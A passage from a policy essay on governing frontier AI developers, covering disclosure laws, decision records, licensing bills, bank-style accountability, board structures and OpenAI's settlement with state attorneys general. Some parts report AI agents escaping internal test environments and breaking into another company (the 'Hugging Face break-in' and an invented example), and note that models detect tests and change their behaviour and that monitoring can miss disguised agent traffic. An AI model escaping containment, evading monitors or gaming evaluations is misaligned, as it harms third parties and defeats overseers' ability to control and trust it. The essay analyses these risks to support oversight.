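| SB 53 summary of internal risks | The company; no named person | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
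| SB 53 whistleblower reports | Employees, anonymously if they wish | Officers and directors, every quarter | Nothing |
| EU framework and model reports | The company, which allocates the responsibilities | The AI Office | Summaries, where needed |
| US registration statement | Senior officers and most directors | Securities and Exchange Commission | Nearly all of it |

Securities law is still a weak safety tool. A fact is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a danger mostly to people other than investors may not qualify. Alphabet makes more than $100 billion a year in profit, so an incident there might have to be very expensive before investors could bring a claim that the company hid it. Silence is also often lawful. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule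 over an omission unless it makes another statement misleading. And if a developer warns investors that its models could cause a catastrophe and then releases them anyway, it has not deceived investors about that risk.

The penalties also come late. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, to settle charges that they had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Neither admitted wrongdoing. By then, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

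### What a useful disclosure would contain

A company can publish hundreds of pages about its governance without revealing who could have stopped a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, which would ask every developer three questions: who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes; who outside it checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, which gives them an interest in the answer.

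To count as valid, an answer needs four parts:

- A named person who owns the decision.
- The date on which the arrangement began or will begin.
- A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- A stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of an independent observer, or else an admission that neither has happened.

OpenAI has not yet published enough about its Safety and Security Committee to pass this test. The committee's chair is known, but its deliberations are secret, so outsiders cannot count how often it has changed a decision. They have also not seen its power to halt a release tested.

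The first measure that supporters propose is a record of every consequential decision, which the company begins before it acts and completes afterwards. In the invented example below, an outside supervisor reads the company's whole record and the public gets a summary.

| Part of the record | Entry | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | On 3 February the head of testing reports that the model left its restricted network in 3 of 200 trials | That the record exists |
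| Challenge | On 5 February a security engineer writes that the monitoring would miss an agent that disguised its traffic, and asks for a 30-day delay | That someone challenged the decision, but not who |
| Decision | On 9 February the chief product officer overrides the warning, writes down her reasons and releases the model to 200 business customers | Her name, and that she overrode a warning |
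| Stop and reversal | The company can cut off all access within an hour, and an observer watched it test this in January | Nothing further |
| Outcome | On 2 March a customer's agent breaks into another firm, and the company cuts off access | What happened |

A public review would follow, but it would judge the decision rather than the result. If the chief product officer had shown in writing that newer monitoring did catch disguised traffic, that record would support her decision even though the release went badly. If she had given no reason, reviewers would see that she ignored a warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on this distinction because people judged only on results start avoiding hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

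The record would show that a product officer made the decision, which a government could not learn from any charter. It would also show whether anyone could still undo the decision. If the company had published the model's weights instead of selling access, the entry on reversal would have to show that nobody could recall them.

The demand to name a single person for each decision suits officers better than boards, because directors decide by majority vote. When a board keeps for itself the decision to release a model, the record should state the exact question the directors voted on and how each of them voted. Naming only the chair would give the public someone to blame without explaining the decision.

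AI agents need a record too, because an agent keeps running after the person who started it moves to other work. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date.

The second measure is a supervisor with the authority to stop certain actions. METR, the evaluator inside Anthropic, is not known to have this authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to work inside the company but be paid from a fund to which all the developers contribute. It would take a concern to a named manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If necessary, it could stop a short list of actions, such as a very large training run or the use of agents outside a closed test environment. The person with that power would not report to the chief executive.

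Legal powers are not enough if the regulator doesn't use them. Switzerland's financial supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The third measure is to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long independent reviewers needed to check it. Suppose a developer needs 80 days to build each model and reviewers need 90 to check one. If the developer starts each model as soon as it finishes the last, the successor will be ready ten days before reviewers finish checking its predecessor. The proposal calls the unresolved findings that pass from one generation to the next "review debt". It does not claim that any ratio between the two times is safe. Instead, the developer would publish in advance which checks it must complete before its next major step.

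To support this measure, they cite the events before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. SB 53's 15-day limit runs from the day a company discovers a critical incident, so it puts little pressure on a company that is slow to understand what it has seen.

### Private overseers in return for legal protection

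*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers an incentive to accept outside scrutiny instead of compelling them to. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them each year. Developers could choose whether to join a body, and which one. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) over what customers did with its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

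Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose suppliers do not pay for the frauds people commit with them. He also distrusts lawsuits as a way of setting safety standards, because judges and juries without expertise would set the first rules, in whatever order cases arrived. Victims would tend to sue the richest company involved rather than the most culpable one, and only about half of the money paid out in such suits reaches them.

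Developers might all choose the most lenient overseer. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke an overseer's licence, which would remove the legal protection from every developer that overseer had certified. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid a lax overseer. But the commission might hesitate to impose such a broad penalty. If one overseer had certified three of the largest developers, revoking its licence over a failure at one would immediately expose the other two to lawsuits.

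Ball would regulate the whole company rather than particular models, because models change almost weekly and new training methods can make any threshold obsolete. This would help with the problem of boards, since an overseer could examine how a company makes its decisions. But accepting an overseer would protect a developer from liability only for misuse by customers. The developer would remain liable for one of the gravest risks, that its own agents escape during an internal test and attack another company, as OpenAI's did.

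California came close to adopting this idea. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. Under an early version of the bill, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have protected developers less than Ball's ideal, but the protection would still have been valuable.

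The signed law drops the presumption and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is better than Ball's plan for anyone hurt by a negligently built model, because victims keep their rights. But it gives developers much less reason to seek an audit, particularly if the verifier might record something a victim's lawyer could use.

### If nobody outside can stop a release

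Critics object that a company can disclose everything the law requires and release a dangerous model anyway. SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a release. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited, and asks whether regulation centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives a further reason for doubt. He compares six ways of governing AI, from software that American courts use in sentencing to the promises of frontier developers. The sentencing software is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, so forcing disclosure would largely solve the problem. But some recent frontier models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even an honest company may publish a misleading result. Rost made all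 the ratings himself and offers his conclusions as hypotheses. He also cannot tell from his sample whether oversight is weaker at the frontier because the models are more capable or because the rules there are mostly voluntary.

His argument weakens the case for some disclosures more than others. A model that cheats on a test can make a risk assessment worthless, but the cheating doesn't change who had the authority to release the model or whether an engineer objected. Publishing those facts can also help people who already have the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's committee and the four directors chosen by Anthropic's trust might learn something from a quarterly whistleblower report that management would not tell them. The same report would achieve little at SpaceX if Elon Musk had read it and still wanted the release to go ahead.

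Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that publication alone stops nothing. They ask for it first because a single developer can do it within days, without slowing its work or waiting for its rivals. Customers and investors could then refuse to deal with companies that gave no proper answer. If they didn't, Rosenbacke and colleagues admit, the first company to publish would have taken on a burden for nothing. The power to stop a release would come later, through contracts that took effect only once enough developers had signed. Even those might fail when a halt threatened years of work, because a developer could withdraw or move the work out of reach. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore expect lasting oversight of the most powerful systems to require laws on licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

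## The view that developers and their directors should be licensed

Under a licensing law, a developer would need the state's permission before it trained or released certain models. A disclosure law lets the developer go ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. Supporters of licensing want to require permission for the few decisions that nobody could undo. For example, if a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, a regulator can fine the developer afterwards but cannot recall the copies.

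Limited liability also weakens the threat of fines and lawsuits. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model early, with one chance in a thousand of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is a bad bet for the world. But the owners can lose at most their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is only $1 billion and they come out $2 billion ahead on average.

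The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that rules applied in advance work better than liability when the people who cause harm could not pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. He argued that liability works better when companies know much more about the risks than officials do, and that it usually costs less to run. The harm from frontier AI could exceed any company's wealth, which favors regulation, but the companies know far more than the state, which favors liability. The case for licensing therefore depends heavily on whether a regulator could learn enough to know which models to refuse. Tallarita, the critic of self-government, nevertheless thinks it "inevitable" that AI will need public governance, according to Hinks's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’* (2023).

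### Models, companies and people

Aviation regulators license the aircraft's design, the airline and the pilot. A government could do the same for AI.

| Licence for | Aviation equivalent | What the regulator judges | What happens if it withdraws the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Certificate for an aircraft design | Test results and safeguards | One product stops |
| A company | Airline's operating certificate | Procedures, security, finances and owners | All the work it covers stops |
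| A person | Pilot's licence | Honesty, competence and record | One person leaves and the company continues |

A licence that covered only the release of models would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. A company licence could also cover training and internal use. But withdrawing it might cut off hospitals and ministries that rely on the company's models, so a regulator would hesitate. Removing one executive is a much smaller step, so the threat is more believable.

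### The European Union's powers over models

The European Union does not license AI models, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models. Its AI Office can request documents. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, appoint outside experts to help, and demand access to it, including its source code. The Commission can then require the company to comply with the Act, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

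Before it orders anything, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, so officials do not have to write the safeguards themselves.

The main difference from a licence is that a developer doesn't have to keep its model off the market until officials decide. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this threshold if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission must also justify any intervention, and can order safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", whereas a developer seeking a licence would have to show that its model was safe enough.

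The Commission can therefore act quickly only against a danger it already suspects. Its orders also apply only to the European market, so making a company withdraw a model there would not stop it from training the model in California or selling it in Brazil.

### Bills before the US Congress

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 explicitly rejected mandatory licensing and preclearance, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). It set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government 30 days of access to certain models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. But that same month the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In August five Democratic senators complained of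 unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). This helps the case for licensing, because if officials are going to block models anyway, developers and the public would both be better off with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

Senator Warner's own bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, comes closest to requiring approval. A developer would have to register each frontier model and give its weights to the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The fine for not doing so would be at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available. A developer that complied would not be fined if its model did badly in the NSA's tests, so the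 bill would give the NSA a chance to test each model without ensuring that the model is safe.

The Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. This would cover a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold would miss. But a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had tested the model. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it is with the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026).

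The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the examiners instead of the developers. A new under secretary of commerce would approve independent organisations to assess any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The under secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then ignored. Assessors would thus have a business reason to write critical reports, unlike the auditors under the White House Accord.

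To pass, a developer would need enough safeguards for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $40 billion could pass, although many people would want the losses reduced further. The under secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but could not lower it, even if better methods allowed developers to train dangerous models with less computation.

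A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Like the EU's powers, this power is for emergencies, but it also covers training. In September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, adds that the bill would bring California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier safety laws under federal control.

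The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill that WLRN describes, would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that they also debated involving federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Their talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

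### How bank supervisors reach individuals

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because they could rarely show who had been responsible for a failure. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016.

A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior role, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or chair of the board's risk committee. The regulator checks the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness, and may interview them. The application includes a written statement of the candidate's responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of all these statements, so that officials can find any duty that nobody has been assigned.

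If the bank later breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that part of the business. It can punish that manager if it proves they did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Penalties include fines, withdrawal of approval and a prohibition order, which can bar someone from the whole financial industry. The manager can take the case to a tribunal.

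In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts, some for weeks. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank had good enough evidence that its supplier was ready. An AI executive who accepted a testing team's word that a model was safe could fail in the same way. This kind of enforcement can also be slow, and a frontier developer may replace its models many times in five years.

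American regulators vet only some senior bankers in advance. They review the officers of new banks, and a troubled bank must give notice of a new director or senior executive so that its regulator can object. To ban somebody from banking, a regulator generally has to prove that the person broke the law, breached a duty or acted unsafely; that this harmed or endangered the bank or its depositors, or enriched the person; and that the person was dishonest or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. John Stumpf, a former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban in 2020 after the bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. An AI version of this test would have to count danger to the public as well as to the company, because a reckless release might make the company richer.

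### A named executive for model releases

Suppose a developer asks a regulator to approve its new head of releases. Under her statement of responsibilities, she decides whether each model goes to customers. Before she approves one, she must confirm that the tests are complete, that the monitoring works and that the company can cut off access. The chief executive's statement lets him overrule her only in writing. When the regulator compares the statements, it finds that nobody is responsible for agents that run inside the company during tests. It withholds approval until the company makes somebody responsible for them.

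In May the testers get past a model's safeguards in 4 of 100 attempts, but the company's own limit is 1 in 100. The chief executive wants to release the model before a rival does. If the head of releases approves it without reading the report, the regulator can ban her. If she refuses and he overrules her, he has to explain the decision instead. If she waits for a repair and the next test meets the limit, she has probably taken reasonable steps, even if criminals later find a way past the safeguards that nobody foresaw.

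The threat of a ban would also help a director argue against a release that the chief executive wanted. She could tell him that approving it might end her career, and Schelling thought that being unable to concede gave negotiators power. A chief executive could still try to appoint someone more pliable, so the regulator would have to approve the chief executive too.

Controlling holders are harder to regulate this way. Removing xAI's release executive would achieve little if Elon Musk could choose an equally willing successor. American banking law partly addresses this problem by forbidding a banned person to vote for a bank's directors. Anyone who wants to acquire control of a bank must also give 60 days' notice to its regulator, who can object on grounds of competence or integrity. A similar law for AI would need to cover the trustees and the members of Founder LLC at Anthropic, who choose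 directors but may not manage anything themselves.

### A compulsory safety committee

Licensing people does not give a safety-minded director more votes. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose changing the board itself by amending state company law to require an AI safety committee at every AI start-up. They consider OpenAI's combination of a charity and a business ineffective, partly because the leaders of its team for controlling very capable AI resigned in May 2024.

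The committee would consist of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It is modeled on the audit committee of a listed company, which oversees the accounts and must normally include a financial expert. The safety committee would keep up with the risks, require periodic audits, and recommend a compliance framework to the board, then set up a structure for holding managers to that framework. It is not clear that either member of Anthropic's present safety committee would qualify.

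Fan and Nguyen would let the committee make recommendations and demand audits, but they do not expressly give it the power to block a release. On a board of seven, its three members would need one more vote to do so. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates, which would give investors some influence over who appears on it. A law for start-ups might not cover Alphabet or Meta.

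### Two boards and development gates

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Carter, 2026) proposes a more thorough change, in which Delaware would create a new legal category, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation", with one board for management and another for technical oversight. The law would define each board's powers and set mandatory "development gates" for AI systems. Carter argues that voluntary structures, including Anthropic's trust, cannot withstand commercial pressure because companies need so much capital.

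The plan adapts German company law, under which a management board runs the company and a supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers. Nobody can sit on both boards. The supervisory board does not manage the business, but certain transactions need its consent. If it refuses, the managers can ask the shareholders to overrule it, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

A gate could work in the same way. A statute might require the technical board's consent before a very large training run, before staff use a new model inside the company, and before release. Managers would have to present their evidence to the board at each gate. The board would then have the authority to stop training, which even OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not expressly have. If the German override applied at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes in 2025 would not be enough to overrule the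 technical board, and he would also need more than a third of everyone else's votes.

The technical board's independence would depend largely on who appointed it. At most large German companies, shareholders elect at least half of the supervisory board. Copying that rule would let a controlling shareholder choose many of their own overseers. Separate boards can also miss what managers hide. Volkswagen had a supervisory board throughout the years it sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

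Both proposals also rely on the law of the state where a company is incorporated. A developer that disliked Delaware's new rules could move to another state, as SpaceX did in 2024. A federal licence could prevent this by requiring the committee or the second board for any developer that trains large models anywhere in the country.

### Capture, incumbents and delay

WLRN reports that President Trump asked in September when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. For example, if compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half.

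High thresholds address much of this objection, because the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would not apply to a start-up until it had become a very large company. But a small developer with an unusually efficient method could build a dangerous model under lighter rules.

A regulator can also come to depend on the companies it supervises. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, defends outside regulation of AI but warns against letting corporations undermine it. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice after it was certified. AI regulators would face similar pressure to delegate, because most people who can judge a frontier model work for developers that pay far more than a government does. The FRONTIER Act would use private assessors with no ties to the industry, but these assessors would have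 to hire from the same small group of experts. Checking whether an executive read a warning takes much less technical skill, so the shortage of experts is a weaker objection to licensing people than to licensing models.

Officials might also use licences for political ends. A government in a dispute with a developer, as the Trump administration has been with Anthropic, could use safety as a pretext for refusing to license its next model. Published criteria and quick appeals to a court would reduce this danger but not remove it, because judges tend to defer to the executive on national security.

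Delaying a model's release has drawbacks, particularly if the model would help defenders find security flaws. Three weeks of testing is short compared with the months that training takes, and some of it could overlap with the company's own tests. A thorough review might take much longer. Lawmakers could require automatic approval if officials missed a deadline, but an understaffed regulator would then be approving models it had not examined.

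The last common objection is that developers would move abroad. Moving would not help a company that still wanted American or European customers, because both the AI Act and the FRONTIER Act apply to models that foreign companies supply there. Licensing has much less effect on a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free and has no business or assets to lose in the country that requires the license. Supporters can reply that the most capable models still come from a few American companies, but this reply weakens as others catch up.

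### What developers have asked for

Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A company can support mandatory rules without supporting licensing, since a national disclosure law would also be mandatory.

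Anthropic has gone further by offering lawmakers a draft bill, which CNA described in October. Independent evaluators would examine developers periodically and tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. The judge could suspend it only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

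The word "imminent" matters because it might exclude foreseeable risks. If a model could help a terrorist group build a weapon over the next year, a judge might not call the risk imminent until the group had begun building it. The draft would also bar every other part of the government from suspending a model, which would protect Anthropic from another order like the one in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. As CNA describes it, the draft gives officials no say over who serves as a developer's director or executive.

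## The view that governments should bargain for control

People who favour bargaining want terms fitted to each company. A trust and seven founders control Anthropic, a charity controls OpenAI and Elon Musk controls xAI, but a licensing law would apply the same rules to every developer. The government can bargain when a company needs something from it, which might be permission for a merger, a security clearance, a subsidy or the settlement of a lawsuit. In return, the government asks for rights over the board, such as a safety committee that the chief executive cannot dismiss, a director approved by officials, or a veto over certain decisions.

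A regulator's bargaining power depends heavily on when it makes its request. Suppose investors will put $40 billion into a developer only if a regulator approves its restructuring, and the regulator asks for a committee that can halt releases. Managers expect the committee to cost the company $5 billion in delayed sales. They will accept if the investment is worth more than that to them. If the regulator makes the same request a month after the money arrives, it has no approval left to withhold, and the managers can refuse.

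A government that bargains also doesn't have to wait for a legislature to act, and a company that has signed the terms will struggle to argue later that officials had no right to impose them. Supporters can accept that a good corporate structure is not enough by itself. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, despite their different legal forms. If she is right, a government gains little from a better structure unless somebody outside the company can enforce it.

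### Why charity law gave two states a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. The directors of a charity may not transfer its assets to investors on terms that defeat its purpose. A charity has no shareholders to object if they try, so the law makes a public official responsible for enforcing this limit. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, even if the charity is legally based elsewhere.

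OpenAI originally wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It had reason to hurry because investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, according to The Conversation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. California signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced the next day that it would not object. The Japanese investor SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later.

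Neither state needed an AI law to do this. But their leverage came from OpenAI's history as a charity, and no attorney general could have used charity law in the same way against Meta or Anthropic, which were never charities. The states also lost some of that leverage once they let the restructuring go ahead.

Officials bargain for their own priorities as well as for safety. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside its commitment on safety. The memorandum itself opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue. Keeping a headquarters in San Francisco does not protect people elsewhere from a dangerous model, and a company can offer such a concession to avoid a harder one.

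### What OpenAI agreed to

The memorandum is between the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit. The company that builds the models did not sign in its own name, so most of the terms work through the nonprofit's control of it. Delaware's conditions are nearly the same.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and needs its written approval to change it | The nonprofit can give up the shares that carry this right |
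| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission | OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety decision |
| Safety and Security Committee | It can require safeguards or halt a release, and has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety actions | The contract that creates the approval right is not public |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director sit only on the nonprofit's board | The other directors can outvote them |
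| Notice | The state hears at least 21 days before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes | The state gets no veto |
| Remedies | A San Francisco court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone | The agreement sets no penalty |

The nonprofit's rights come from a special class of stock. While the nonprofit holds that stock, the company needs its written approval to sell itself, change its governance guidelines, or create most kinds of shares that carry a vote for directors. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but the memorandum does not describe its power to remove them as exclusive, so other shareholders may have that power too. The nonprofit's board, which has about a dozen members, decides whether to give up the stock, so the arrangement depends on their continued support.

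The rule on safety decisions is in the company's charter, but its scope is uncertain. OpenAI's managers might propose, for example, to cut a model's testing from eight weeks to three so that it can go on sale before a rival's. Directors would be barred from considering lost sales if the board treated this as a safety decision, but not if the chief executive presented it as product scheduling. The memorandum does not state who decides how to classify such a proposal.

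Even a director who follows the rule might vote for the shorter test. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits from getting a model with medical uses five weeks earlier. The rule excludes the shareholders' interests but does not specify how much risk directors should accept.

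The approval right may be the most valuable term. The committee's express power to halt covers only releases, but the memorandum also puts it in charge of reviewing safety practices in model development. A right to approve safety actions in development could cover a training run or an internal test. Whether it does will depend on the wording of a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The attorney general receives a copy of that contract and of any important amendment.

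Bonta also obtained the right for his office to meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The 21-day notice covers a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special rights, and a move out of California. The 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete, and the nonprofit pays for the experts the state hires to study the notice. If OpenAI agreed to sell control to a larger company, Bonta would have three weeks to ask a judge to stop the sale.

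A judge could probably order OpenAI to do something specific that it had promised, such as appointing a separate director. An order requiring directors to have the right motives would be much harder to get. Because there is no fixed penalty, OpenAI may also pay nothing for a small breach unless the state is willing to litigate. However, the state kept its existing powers over charities, and its promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given it accurate information.

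Critics doubted from the start that this was enough. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer when journalists asked how it would keep the nonprofit independent. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), campaigners considered the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but contrary to the charitable mission.

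A scholar of nonprofits writing for The Conversation noticed that OpenAI's latest tax filing had dropped the word "safely" from its mission, and he thinks this will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The change matters less than he suggests, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one in the tax filing. His comparison with Health Net, a California health plan, is more useful. When Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation. OpenAI's nonprofit got about 26%, and it shares many of its directors with the company.

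### The first year

The best evidence about OpenAI comes from Musk's lawsuit against the company. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. It had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, accepts this as evidence that the committee can use its powers. In the testimony that the coalition quotes, Kolter did not say why the delays happened or how long they lasted, so an outsider cannot tell whether either requested delay was expensive for the company.

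OpenAI has put more emphasis on the nonprofit's giving. It expects the nonprofit to invest at least $1 billion over a year in medical research, help for workers, protection against AI risks and community programmes. The nonprofit granted only $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The increase does not show whether the nonprofit supervises the company. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He did not mention that, under the memorandum, the nonprofit's committee is supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

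The coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 OpenAI commitments in September 2026 and could confirm that the company was keeping five of them. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as possible breaches and one, on protecting teenagers, as partly met. The remaining three were not yet due or impossible to assess. The coalition is not neutral, but the eight presumptions should worry governments more than the three possible breaches, because only OpenAI and the two attorneys general's offices can tell whether, for example, the promised meetings took place.

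One suspected breach is of the company's duty to supply, free of charge, the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs. The coalition found no sign that anyone works full time on overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to run its grants. A committee of part-time directors can ask for a delay when staff bring it a finished model, but it is much less able to notice that agents have been escaping from a test environment for weeks. It is still unknown whether anyone told the committee about the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI has put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation.

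Another suspected breach concerns the requirement that independent directors form a majority of the company's board. The board itself decides who counts as independent. Two bank executives who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are important customers of OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, also cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which OpenAI's chief executive, its president and another director held personal stakes. This doesn't prove that any director put money before safety, but it does mean that an attorney general who accepted the word "independent" without defining it got less than he or she might have thought.

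OpenAI met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, to the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since only two of the eleven directors are now separate. That is fair, but the states had asked for no more. If they had required a majority of separate directors, the nonprofit's board would have been able to dismiss the company's directors without any member having to vote for their own removal.

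Both states have since taken legal action over the July break-in. Delaware has served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California has sued OpenAI, which says the case singles it out for an industry-wide problem, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

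### The order against Facebook

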